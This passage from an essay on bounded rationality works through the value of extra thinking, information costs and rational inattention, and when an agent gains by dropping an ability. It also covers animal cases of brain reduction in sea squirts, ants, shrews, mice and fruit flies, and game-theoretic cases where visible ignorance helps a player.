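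In the earlier choice, act A pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and act B always pays 4. Suppose each step of thought is as reliable as the 80 percent test, and errors in different steps are independent. The first step, like that test, is then worth taking at any cost below 1.

If each step of thinking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent should think once and then act. After a good answer, A is worth 8. A bad second answer would only cancel the first and leave A worth 5, still more than B. After a bad answer, a second step would add at most 0.48, even counting the steps that might follow it.

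If each step of thinking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, the agent should take a second step even after a good first answer. The second answer can't change its choice by itself, but a bad one would return the agent to even odds, where a third step is worth taking. The option of a third step gives the second a net value of about 0.16, so an agent that judged each step in isolation would stop too soon.

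Designers of AI agents use the same argument. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer interfaces, describes more computation as "not an objective in itself". It applies the argument to an agent's reasoning, tool use and checking of results, because all three cause delay.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Someone choosing how much to save for retirement can first choose a method for deciding, and before that a method for choosing among methods, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the problem formally. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for thinking has a new maximisation problem, which itself takes thinking to solve and is typically harder than the original.

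Thorstad describes two attempts to show that the regress ends. In Barton Lipman's work, the series of problems converges to a limit that contains every option for acting or deliberating. Philippe Mongin gave conditions under which all deliberation above some level leads to the same act. Thorstad doubts that these results describe real bounded agents, because they involve very long or even infinite chains of problems.

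Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the program instead of each decision. A designer can spend a long time choosing a program because every decision the program makes will benefit from that work. The program may contain a crude rule, such as a fixed limit on how many moves ahead to look in chess, and it doesn't have to check whether the rule is good. This solution is less complete for an agent that redesigns itself, since its search for a better program also takes computation. At some point it has to use a rule it hasn't fully justified to decide when to stop searching.

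Ortega and colleagues remove the regress in a different way. Their agent simply tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it. An outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and the resources used for thinking, although the agent never calculated one. But such an agent has run out of resources rather than chosen to think less.

In practice, a little metareasoning may be enough. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that in many settings perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none, because the agent would use more computation to reach the same solution, but that some metareasoning can do better than either extreme. For example, a quick check that takes 0.1 units of effort is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing a useless step that takes 0.5. The regress therefore limits how precisely an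 agent can tune its effort, but it is no reason to keep thinking when even a rough estimate shows that further thought isn't worth the effort.

### Putting a price on information

The metareasoning rule requires the agent to compare particular computations. Ortega and colleagues use a more general model, in which the agent starts with a habit, *Q*, that gives each option *x* a probability of being chosen. Thinking changes these probabilities to *P*, and the cost depends on how far *P* is from *Q*. The agent chooses *P* to maximise

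Σ *P*(*x*) × *U*(*x*) − price × Σ *P*(*x*) × log₂[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the amount of information the agent processes, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The solution is

*P*(*x*) is proportional to *Q*(*x*) × 2^(*U*(*x*) / price)

If one option is better than another by exactly the utility the agent gives up to process one bit of information, thinking doubles the odds of choosing the better option over the other.

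Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and that the agent's habit would choose the better one only 10 percent of the time. The formula gives these results:

| Price per bit | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility minus cost of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.10 |

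When information carries no penalty, the agent always chooses the better option. As the penalty rises, its choices move back towards its habit, so having a good habit becomes more beneficial.

Ortega and colleagues derive the information cost from a model of search. They compare a hard decision to finding a long straw in a huge, disordered pile, where the agent can only pull out straws at random until one is long enough. The information cost is proportional to the logarithm of the number of straws the agent expects to inspect. In a simulation with one million options, the number the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to how demanding the agent was, while the quality of its choice rose more and more slowly.

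The model uses a single penalty to represent every limit on the agent, but two methods can take very different amounts of effort to produce the same information. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) compare checking a list one item at a time with repeatedly halving a sorted list. For a list of 1,000 items, the first takes about 500 checks on average and the second about 10. An agent that finds a more efficient method can therefore reduce its effort without making worse decisions.

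### Choosing what to observe

Economists apply the same idea to observation under the name rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), Sims modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information per second. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), studied choices among a few options and replaced the fixed limit with a penalty for each unit of information. Their agent can ask any questions about the options before choosing, and the penalty grows with how much the answers reduce its uncertainty.

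The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as in the previous model, except that the agent's starting probabilities depend on its prior beliefs and on how much effort it takes to get information, rather than being a fixed habit. The agent never spends effort distinguishing facts that would lead it to the same act.

Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveller choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train has a certain payoff of 0.5. Each bus has an even chance of being fast, which is worth 1, or slow, which is worth 0. If exactly one bus is sure to be fast, the traveller ignores the train and tries to find out which bus it is. If the buses always have the same speed, the traveller can ignore one of them. If the train had a payoff of 1 or more, the traveller would take it without looking anything up.

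An agent may decide to observe nothing even when the price of information is finite. In the choice between A and B, learning exactly what A pays takes one bit and is worth 2, so it isn't worthwhile once a bit costs more than 2. But the agent can buy a small fraction of a bit, such as a rare warning that lowers the chance that A pays 10 to about 30 percent, and switch to B when the warning comes. Solving Matějka and McKay's equations for this case shows that some observation remains worthwhile until the price reaches about 8.4 per bit. Above that, the agent should choose A without looking.

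Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying every payoff by ten changes the agent's choices exactly as dividing the cost of information by ten would. Adding an option can also lead an inattentive agent to start gathering information, if the new option is very good in some circumstances and very bad in others. The agent might then discover that an existing option it had ignored is the best one. So an agent that was right to stay ignorant may need to look again when its options change.

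### Stopping early and dismantling an ability

All these models explain why an agent would reduce its effort or information intake, but none explains why it would reduce its capacity. An agent that stops early can still think longer the next time, so it needs a separate reason to dismantle an ability, such as saving the resources needed to maintain it.

Suppose an agent has an ability that costs 2 a day to maintain. It yields 5 a day while the agent is searching, for instance for a place to live or a supplier, and 0.5 a day once the agent has settled. Rebuilding it would cost 30. During a search, keeping the ability gives a net gain of 3 a day. Once the agent has settled, keeping it gives a net loss of 1.5 a day. If the agent will eventually have to rebuild the ability, dropping it pays only when

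1.5 × (days settled) > 30

so the settled period must last more than 20 days. If the agent will never search again, it should drop the ability at once.

The threshold also depends on how long the next search will last. The ability gains the agent 3 a day during a search, so rebuilding it is worthwhile only if the search will last more than 10 days. If the search will last only 4 days, the agent would do better to manage without the ability and lose 12. Dropping the ability would then be worthwhile after only 8 settled days.

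Uncertainty about future needs can raise the threshold in at least two ways. One is that the agent might suddenly need the ability while it is settled, with no time to rebuild it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day of an emergency in which the ability would be worth 50. This adds 0.5 a day to the value of keeping it, so dropping it saves only 1 a day and the threshold rises to 30 days. If the chance is 3 percent a day, the agent should never drop the ability.

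The agent may also be unsure how long it will stay settled. Suppose the period is equally likely to last 6 days or 54. The expected length of 30 days is above the original threshold, and dropping the ability at once has an expected gain of 45 − 30 = 15. But the agent could wait for 6 days and drop the ability only if the settled period continues. It would then have a one in two chance of gaining 1.5 × 48 − 30 = 42, for an expected gain of 21. If both possible lengths grow in the same proportion, dropping the ability at once is better than waiting only when the expected length exceeds 50 days.

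This second effect depends on the agent learning something by waiting. If the settled period had the same chance of ending every day, however long it had lasted, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and the threshold would stay at 20 days.

The difference between searching and settling fits what we know about learning. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that information is worth more when a learner will have more opportunities to use it, so people should explore less and rely more on what they already know as they get older. He also points out that machines, unlike people, can copy what they have learned directly to other machines. If a program can store a copy of an ability and restore it for 3 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 2 days. The program should then readily remove idle abilities from active use, but it would gain very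 little by deleting the stored copies.

Omohundro's resource balance principle implies that a machine with limited memory may also drop an ability to make room for a new one. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a learning agent whose program is too small may never reach a stable design and will have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

### Relying on an adviser

An agent may not need to rebuild an ability if someone else can provide the same answers. Suppose a trusted adviser does what the agent's own ability did and charges 1 for each day the agent asks for help. During a search, the agent gains 4 a day instead of 3. Once settled, it can stop paying the adviser and avoid the loss of 1.5 a day. It should drop its own ability if it can be confident that this arrangement will last.

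Using an adviser has drawbacks besides the fee. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013) describes a physician who consults an expert computer system, has to wait for its recommendation, and may not be able to understand the reasons for it. In the search example above, the agent should accept such drawbacks during a search only if they add up to less than 1 a day.

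Dependence also weakens the agent's bargaining position. Before it drops the ability, it would pay the adviser at most 2 a day for the same answers, because that is what its own upkeep costs. If it has dropped the ability and faces a 20-day search, rebuilding would cost 30, or 1.5 a day, on top of the upkeep, so the adviser could charge up to 3.5 a day before rebuilding became the better choice. If the agent had a stored copy that it could restore for 3, the limit would be only 2.15.

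An agent without the ability may also fail to notice if the adviser's answers get worse. It could lower this risk by keeping enough skill to check some of them, or by consulting several advisers who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Both precautions reduce what the agent saves by delegating. Delegation is most attractive when the agent can easily check the results and replace the adviser.

Delegation can also leave the agent with as much cognition as before. Griffiths observes that when people divide up their work, each person can specialise and learn from more data. A surgeon who stops doing their own accounts may spend the time getting better at surgery.

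### Is this an exception to wanting more intelligence?

One objection is that these agents are only using their intelligence efficiently. They still want more of it, and they economise because each bit of thinking subtracts from their payoff. The models support much of this objection. In the example with two options, an agent that loses 0.25 per bit ends up with 0.33, while an agent that loses nothing by thinking ends up with 1. The first agent would therefore give up as much as 0.67 to think without that loss. Ortega and colleagues show that this holds generally, because an agent values a decision problem more highly when it loses less by processing information. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that an agent that loses nothing this way simply maximises expected utility.

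If a larger computer can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as fast and without using more resources, its best program must be at least as good. So a bounded-optimal agent also has no reason to refuse the upgrade, unless other agents would react to it.

I think the objection holds for effort. An agent that stops after one step because a second isn't worth the effort has not given up anything it wants, and it may need considerable intelligence to know when to stop.

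For capacity, the objection is only partly right. The agent would prefer to have the idle ability if upkeep were free. But upkeep costs 2 a day, so the agent is better off without the ability during a long settled period and should turn it down even as a gift. The agent would therefore not always add to its abilities, although it would welcome any ability that yielded more than its upkeep cost.

How often this happens depends on the agent's goals as well as on the resources that thinking uses. An agent that wants one good home may not need to search again for years after finding it. An agent that wants to make as many scientific discoveries as possible may never stop searching, and would then have much less reason to dismantle the abilities it uses to search.

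## Do animals cut back their brains to save energy?

Some animals shrink their brains, or run them less precisely, when food is scarce or their way of life changes, and in several species the change later reverses. The best evidence that this benefits the animal comes from starving fruit flies, which die sooner if researchers force them to form an energy-intensive kind of memory. In ants, shrews and mice, researchers have measured the reduction itself but mostly infer the benefit from how much energy nervous tissue uses. The sea squirt, which Bostrom used as his example, is a weaker example than its reputation suggests.

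### What a brain uses energy for

*Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual figures for humans. The brain makes up less than 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its calories, or 400 kilocalories a day for someone who eats 2,000. Gram for gram, the brain uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body.

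Most of this energy goes on electrical signalling. When one neuron excites another, sodium ions flow into the receiving cell through a synapse, the junction between the two. The cell must pump these ions back out, using one molecule of ATP, the chemical that supplies energy inside cells, for every three ions. If a neuron receives enough excitation, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse to other cells. In the brain's grey matter, receiving excitatory signals uses about 57 percent of the energy for electrical signalling, and firing uses about 23 percent.

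An animal could therefore save energy by having a smaller brain or by running the same brain on weaker signals. The first is only roughly a cut in capacity and the second only roughly a cut in effort, because a smaller brain may still do everything the animal needs, while weaker signals may leave the animal unable to see differences it could see before.

### The sea squirt replaces its brain

Adult sea squirts have brains, although a popular joke about academic tenure says that the animal eats its brain once it has settled and no longer needs it. *Sea squirt myths busted*, a 2008 post on the blog NeuroDojo, quotes the biologists Mackie and Burighel, who wrote in 2005 that adults have "perfectly good brains", about ten times larger than those of the larvae. The sea squirt is therefore not a clear example of an agent that finishes its search and then drops the ability to search.

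The larva's brain is small. Ryan and colleagues mapped the larval brain of a common species with an electron microscope and found about 330 cells, 177 of them neurons. Most larval neurons disappear when the animal changes into an adult. According to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*, supporting cells in the larva's nervous system then produce most of the adult's neurons. The animal also loses its tail and light-sensing cells, and gains a working gut and a heart. In *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*, Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026) mapped gene activity in three adult brains and found several distinct zones, including an outer layer where genes for making and receiving chemical signals were highly active.

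An adult sea squirt can feed without its brain, but it grows a new one if the brain is removed. Dahlberg, Auger and colleagues (2009), in *Refining the Ciona intestinalis Model of Central Nervous System Regeneration*, removed the brains of adult sea squirts. The animals looked normal and continued to filter food from the water, but they reacted less to touch. An intact sea squirt usually pulls in its whole body if something touches one of its two siphons, the openings through which water enters and leaves. After the operation, only the touched siphon pulled back. A new, slightly smaller brain formed in about three weeks, and the whole-body response returned. The reflexes may be useful enough to justify a brain even in an animal that stays in one place, but the regrowth could also be a by-product of a general ability to heal.

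Adults of the colonial sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* lose much of their brain shortly before they die. *Contributions from both the brain and the vascular network guide behavior* reports that an individual's brain reaches a maximum of about 900 neurons and then loses them over four days, as the animal's response to touch weakens. *Multiple Forms of Neural Cell Death in the Cyclical Brain Degeneration* describes how all the adults in a colony die together each week, and the colony absorbs their tissue while their buds take over. The colony may benefit from the recycled material, but the individual doesn't live to use anything it saves.

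Sea squirts therefore exchange one set of abilities for another. Once a larva has settled, it no longer needs a nervous system that steers a tail. It builds one that controls siphons instead, and ends up with more nervous tissue in total.

### Ants that stop foraging

Workers of the jumping ant *Harpegnathos saltator* compete in a tournament, and some become egg-layers. Penick, Ghaninia and colleagues (2021), in *Reversible plasticity in brain size, behaviour and physiology*, found that the egg-layers had brains 19 percent smaller than those of foragers. The team then returned some egg-layers to non-reproductive status. Six to eight weeks later, these ants had forager-sized brains, and their behaviour, ovaries and venom production had also changed back.

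These ants resemble the agent that drops an ability after a search and rebuilds it when it has to search again. Without the reversal, the difference in brain size might only mean that ants with small brains tend to win tournaments. The change also has to last long enough to be useful, since an ant that went back to foraging after a few days would have to manage for weeks with a brain that was still growing. Some insects may be unable to regrow their brains. Penick and colleagues note that earlier studies of honeybees and fruit flies found changes in brain volume to be irreversible.

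The experiment provides much weaker evidence that the brain shrinks to save energy. A smaller brain could leave an ant more energy to make eggs, but many other traits change along with the brain. It could also shrink because an egg-layer has less to learn and remember, or as a side effect of some other change in its body. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how much energy the smaller brain saves and whether egg-layers with larger brains produce fewer eggs.

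### Shrews in winter

The common shrew has one of the highest metabolic rates per gram of any mammal, according to *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression in mammalian brain size plasticity* (Thomas, Richter and colleagues, 2025). It stores little fat, has to eat every few hours, and shrinks for the winter instead of hibernating or migrating. Shrews born in early summer quickly reach a first peak in size, begin to shrink in late summer and are smallest around February. They grow again in spring, breed, and die within about 18 months of birth. Biologists call this cycle Dehnel's phenomenon and have also found it in moles, stoats and weasels.

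Lázaro, Nováková and colleagues (2021), in *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size*, combined results from many populations of common shrews. On average, brain mass fell by 21 percent from summer to winter and then rose by 10 percent. Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2018), in *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew*, looked at separate brain regions in 30 shrews from southern Germany, ten at each stage of life. After correcting for body size, they found these changes in volume:

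| Region | Summer to winter | Winter to following spring and summer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | −16% | +10% |
| Hypothalamus | −32% | +48% |
| Thalamus | −28% | +28% |
| Neocortex | −28% | +4% |
| Hippocampus | −10% | +8% |
| Cerebellum | +8% | +1% |

The small rise in the neocortex could be due to chance, as could both changes in the cerebellum.

These results do not fit the simple account that the shrew cuts whatever uses the most energy. Lázaro and colleagues predicted that if saving energy were the only reason, the thalamus would shrink least because it needs relatively little, but it was among the regions that shrank most. They also expected the hippocampus, which supports spatial memory, to shrink a lot because shrews have smaller territories in winter, but it shrank less than the brain as a whole.

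The 2018 study compared different animals, because the researchers had to kill a shrew to measure its brain. Baldoni, Reisert and colleagues (2025), in *Programmed seasonal brain shrinkage in the common shrew via water loss*, instead used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to scan live shrews in summer and again after recapturing them in winter. The brains were about 9 percent smaller in winter. The proportion of water inside cells fell by about 7 percent, and the proportion outside cells rose. Microscope counts showed no overall loss of brain cells between summer and winter, and an increase in the olfactory bulb, which processes smell. Baldoni and colleagues concluded that the brain shrinks because its cells lose water and become smaller, not because they die.

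One of their results complicates this explanation, because shrews with larger changes in water content did not clearly lose more brain volume. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a connection, but other processes may contribute to the shrinkage. The 2018 study, for example, found shorter or thinner branches on neurons in some regions.

Keeping the cells alive probably makes it easier for the shrew to restore its brain in spring. It also makes the energy saving less certain, because the lost water used no energy. Baldoni and colleagues suggest that cells taking in less water may need less energy to keep their ions in balance, but they did not measure how much energy the brains used.

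Shrews need less food in winter because they weigh less. Lázaro and colleagues (2021) report that they use the same amount of energy per gram as in summer, even when the air is as much as 30°C colder. Thicker fur helps to keep them warm. Body mass falls by about 21 percent, so the brain shrinks roughly in proportion to the rest of the body. If the brain uses a tenth of a shrew's energy and its needs fall in proportion to its mass, shrinking it would save about 2 percent of the shrew's total energy use, out of the 21 percent that the shrew saves altogether.

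Even 2 percent might help an animal that is always close to starvation, but no one has shown directly that shrews survive better because their brains shrink. Thomas and colleagues still call energy saving a hypothesis. The braincase shrinks more towards the north-east of Europe, where winters are harsher, which gives the hypothesis some support. Brain mass showed no such trend in the 2021 analysis, though fewer studies had measured it.

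The smaller brain seems to have a drawback. The 2018 paper describes an earlier experiment in which winter shrews learned spatial tasks less well than both summer juveniles and spring adults. Age alone can't explain this, because the adults were older than the winter animals and did better. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The Max Planck Society's *Rare seasonal brain shrinkage in shrews is driven by water loss* (2025) lists the effects on navigation and coordination among the questions researchers still want to answer. If a winter shrew has a smaller territory to learn, it may lose little by learning more slowly.

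### Coarser vision in hungry mice

An animal can also save energy without shrinking its brain. Padamsey and colleagues restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they had lost 15 percent of their weight. They then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice could eat until they were full before each recording, so the results reflect weeks of scarcity rather than short-term hunger.

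Excitatory currents in these neurons were 29 percent smaller than in well-fed mice, so the cells needed 29 percent less ATP to pump the ions out again. The comparison used 29 cells from food-restricted mice and 35 from well-fed ones. In another 19 mice, measurements with a fluorescent sensor also showed that the cortex used ATP more slowly. If excitatory currents account for 57 percent of the energy used for electrical signalling here, as they do in grey matter generally, the weaker currents save about 17 percent of that energy.

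Despite the weaker currents, the neurons fired as often as before, because a given current now changed a cell's voltage more and the cell's resting voltage was closer to the level at which it fires.

These changes also made the neurons less precise. When a neuron rests close to its firing level, small random changes in voltage are more likely to make it fire. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to lines at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice the range of angles that made them fire was 32 percent broader. A neuron that responds best to vertical lines would fire more often when the lines were slightly tilted.

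To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers trained 28 mice to find a hidden platform in water by swimming towards one of two striped patterns. The food-restricted mice learned the task as well as the others. They also matched them when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but made more mistakes at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically clear. Food restriction had therefore impaired only fine distinctions, which may matter little to a mouse that can still tell food from a predator.

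The change seems to be a regulated response, not just damage from a poor diet. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and the food-restricted mice had much less of it. Giving them extra leptin for ten days restored their neurons' normal tuning. The cortex had therefore kept the ability to process fine detail, which makes this case closer to a cut in effort than in capacity. Padamsey and colleagues did not test whether the energy saving helped the mice survive.

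Female mice responded less to food restriction. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, compared females with males from their earlier work. Females needed more severe food restriction than males to lose 15 percent of their weight, yet their leptin fell by only 28 percent, against 72 percent in males.

The team then blocked ATP production and measured how quickly the sensor's signal faded while the mice watched a film. Food restriction increased the time the signal took to fall by half, from 8.5 to 10.5 minutes in males and from 8.7 to 9.7 minutes in females. Neurons became 27 percent less selective for angle in males and 13 percent less in females. The changes in females were not statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as in males, and with 7 to 12 females in each group, the experiment could have missed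 a small effect.

In darkness, food restriction did not change the mice's ATP use in either sex. The males therefore seem to have saved energy on processing what they saw rather than on maintaining the tissue.

The sexes may differ because females can save more energy in other ways. When food is short, female mammals lose muscle and bone more readily than males and are more likely to suspend reproduction. If those savings are large enough, they may have less reason to accept coarser vision. The females also kept more of their fat, so their bodies may not have produced the signal that triggers the change in the cortex.

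### Memory in starving flies

Fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour that came with electric shocks. Well-fed flies that rest between training sessions form a long-term memory, which requires their brains to make new proteins. Without the rests, they form a different kind of memory, which fades sooner but uses less energy.

Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, gave the spaced training to flies that had gone without food for 21 hours. The flies still avoided the odour a day later, but two tests showed that they had formed the less demanding kind of memory. A drug that blocks protein production weakened memory in well-fed flies but not in starving ones. Mutant flies with impaired long-term memory did worse than normal flies when both were well fed, but just as well when both were starving. Starving flies that ate sugar just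 before training did form long-term memory.

In well-fed flies, a few neurons that release dopamine become active in slow waves during the rests between training sessions, which allows long-term memory to form. These waves were largely missing in starving flies. Plaçais and Preat genetically altered some flies so that heat would activate these neurons, then warmed them for a minute after each training session. This allowed starving flies to form long-term memories. In a separate test with no food or water, flies with the altered neurons lived about 30 percent less time than flies that had the same training and warming but whose neurons did not respond to heat (36 flies per group).

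Plaçais and Preat also checked whether something other than the memory had shortened the flies' lives. Activating the neurons made no difference to survival when the flies had no training, or when they received odours and shocks at separate times, which taught them nothing. The harm therefore appears only when the flies form the memory.

Of all the animal experiments here, this one tests the benefit most directly, because the researchers undid the reduction and measured how long the flies lived. But it measures only the memory's harm to the fly, since remembering the odour could not help a fly live longer in the laboratory. In the wild, the memory might keep the fly away from danger, and a starving fly would do well to form it if that danger was serious enough and likely to return. Because the flies also had no water, the 30 percent figure may not apply to a fly that is only short of food.

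In a selective-breeding study that Plaçais and Preat cite, male flies from lines with better long-term memory lived shorter lives than usual, and males from lines with worse long-term memory lived longer. This suggests that long-term memory may be a burden even when flies are not starving, although breeding for memory could have changed other traits too.

Starving flies still form some long-term memories. When an odour comes with sugar, hungry flies form a long-term memory of it after a single session. Plaçais and Preat explain that a fly normally learns this way when it has just found food, and the meal provides far more energy than the memory uses. Consistent with this, other researchers found that sweet substances without calories produce only short-term memory. An agent weighing the value of computation would also keep this kind of learning, because knowing which odour leads to food is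 very valuable to a starving animal. A fly that stopped all learning to save energy would probably starve sooner.

Starving flies also keep some unpleasant memories. In *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*, Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022) showed how they can still remember shocks a day after training. Glial cells, which surround and support neurons, turn their own stored fat into ketone bodies, which the neurons use as fuel. When the researchers suppressed an enzyme that neurons need to use ketone bodies, starving flies remembered poorly, while well-fed flies were unaffected. A starving fly therefore gives up the most demanding form of memory but uses stored fat to fuel a less demanding one.

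Food supply affects memory even in flies that are not starving. ESPCI Paris's *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) describes a study in which spaced training with shocks briefly switched on a brain sugar sensor that is normally inactive in well-fed flies. If the flies then ate sugar, the sensor helped consolidate the long-term memory. Flies that had no food at that point formed weaker memories. The need for a meal may be a check that the fly has enough energy to form the memory, though the study did not test that idea.

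### Cavefish without eyes

All the reductions in ants, shrews, mice and flies can reverse within an animal's lifetime. Evolution can also remove an ability from a whole population. River populations of the Mexican tetra, a small fish, have good eyes, but several populations in dark caves are blind. Eyes and the parts of the brain that process their signals both use energy.

A sighted fish in a dark cave would still spend this energy, even though it could never use its eyes, because the light-sensing cells of vertebrates use more energy in darkness than in bright light. Cavefish are therefore a good example of when losing an ability is better than keeping it unused.

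Saving energy may not be the only reason cavefish lost their eyes. Mutations that damage eyes do no harm in the dark, so they can spread by chance. Some of the developmental signals that stop the eyes from growing also give cavefish more taste buds and larger jaws, which help them find food. Selection for those traits could have removed the eyes as a side effect. In that case, the fish would have exchanged one source of information for another.

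### Shrinking when food is plentiful

The flies respond to starvation and the male mice to low leptin, and neither has to foresee that this will save energy. None of these studies shows an animal deliberating about whether to reduce its cognition.

Shrews' braincases can shrink in winter even when food is plentiful. Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2019), in *Seasonal reversible size changes in the braincase and mass of common shrews*, took repeated X-rays of wild shrews and of captive shrews that had unlimited food. The three main groups had between 8 and 17 animals at each stage of the cycle. Captive shrews kept at outdoor temperatures lost 12 percent of their braincase height by winter and regrew most of it in spring. Wild shrews lost 15 percent, which was not clearly different.

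A third group lived at a constant 18°C. Their braincases shrank by 10 percent by winter, then shrank by another 3 percent instead of growing back. Temperature therefore seems to help control the cycle, but it can't be the only influence. Shrews caught in midwinter and kept at outdoor temperatures did not regrow their braincases either, although the researchers measured only three of them the following summer.

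Shrinking its brain before food runs short makes sense for a wild shrew because the change takes months. Lázaro and colleagues suggest that temperature and day length are also more reliable signs of the season than the current food supply. Natural selection suited this response to the winters most shrews face, and the captive shrews' brains shrank even though it no longer helped them. An agent that could plan ahead would have noticed the steady food supply and kept its brain at full size. Starving flies behave more like such an agent, because their response depends on how much they have eaten, spares the memories most likely to lead to food, and ends after a meal.

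## When does a player gain by visibly knowing or computing less?

A player can gain by knowing or computing less when others notice the limit and respond in a way that helps the player more than the missing ability would have. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent knows. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent". Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, quote this passage and give the example of two people about to collide on a crowded street. If one is looking at the ground, the other has to step aside.

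### A driver who cannot swerve

Game theorists study a more dangerous version of this encounter, called Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In this table, the first driver's payoff comes first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

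The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. If the drivers have no way of knowing who should give way, they may end up in a third, in which each goes straight 10 percent of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is then −0.1, and they crash in 1 percent of encounters.

Now suppose the first driver puts on a blindfold in plain view while the car is heading straight. The second driver can see that the first won't react, and has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. The second driver swerves, so the first earns 1 instead of −0.1. Slow thinking would work as well as a blindfold if the second driver could see that the first needs three seconds to react and the cars will meet in two.

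In a game of chicken, a blindfold helps a driver because it removes the chance to back down. A driver who can see could promise to go straight whatever happened, but would do better to break the promise and swerve if the other driver also kept going.

The second driver should swerve whenever the chance that the first will go straight is above 10 percent, so the second driver doesn't have to be sure about the blindfold. If the second driver doesn't notice the blindfold and still goes straight 10 percent of the time, the first driver's expected payoff is −0.1, the same as without the blindfold. The second driver must also be able to swerve. If there is a 5 percent chance that the second car's steering will fail, the blindfolded driver's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.45. If the chance is above 10 percent, the first driver would do better to keep watching the road.

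A driver also gains from a blindfold only if the other driver doesn't wear one. If both choose at the same moment whether to wear one, that choice becomes another game of Chicken, because two blindfolded drivers will crash. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each wears a blindfold about 11 percent of the time and expects a payoff of about −0.2, which is twice the loss they would expect if blindfolds didn't exist.

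### Osborne's game

In Chicken, ignorance makes a player more stubborn. It can also make a player easier to trust, as in a game by the economist Martin Osborne that Wheeler presents. Call Player 1 an investor and Player 2 a manager. The investor decides whether to invest, and at the same time the manager chooses between a shared project and two side deals. One side deal is good for the manager and the other is worthless, and each is equally likely to be the good one. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs (investor's first) are:

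| | Shared project | Good side deal | Worthless side deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor invests | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Investor stays out | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows which side deal is good. If the investor invests, the manager gets 2 from the shared project and an average of 1.5 from picking a side deal at random. If the investor stays out, the manager gets 0.2 from the shared project and an average of 0.15 from a side deal. The manager therefore chooses the shared project in both cases. The investor can work this out and invests, earning 2 instead of 1. The manager also earns 2.

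Now suppose the manager learns which side deal is good, and the investor knows that the manager has learned it. The good side deal pays the manager 3 instead of 2 if the investor invests, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if the investor stays out. The manager will choose it either way, so the investor stays out. The manager's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3, and the investor's from 2 to 1. In Osborne's general version, the 0.2 and 0.3 can be scaled up together to at most 1 and 1.5, so an informed manager never earns more than 1.5.

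The manager cannot credibly promise to ignore the information and choose the shared project. If the investor believed the promise and invested, the manager could earn 3 by breaking it and only 2 by keeping it. An agent deciding alone would not have this problem, because it could ignore the information without having to convince anyone else.

If the manager learned the answer in secret, the investor would still invest and the manager would earn 3. So the information is useful to the manager, and the harm comes from the investor knowing that the manager has it. The investor will invest as long as the manager seems less than 50 percent likely to be informed. But if the manager could look unseen at any time, the investor should expect the manager to look, so the manager needs a way to prove ignorance.

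### How common is harmful information?

A player can also lose by seeing what a rival has done. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, the first makes 6 units and the second's best reply is to make 3, so the first earns 18 and the second only 9. The second firm could announce that it will make 4 units whatever it sees, but it would have a reason to back down, because once the first firm has made 6, making 4 would earn the second firm 8 instead of 9.

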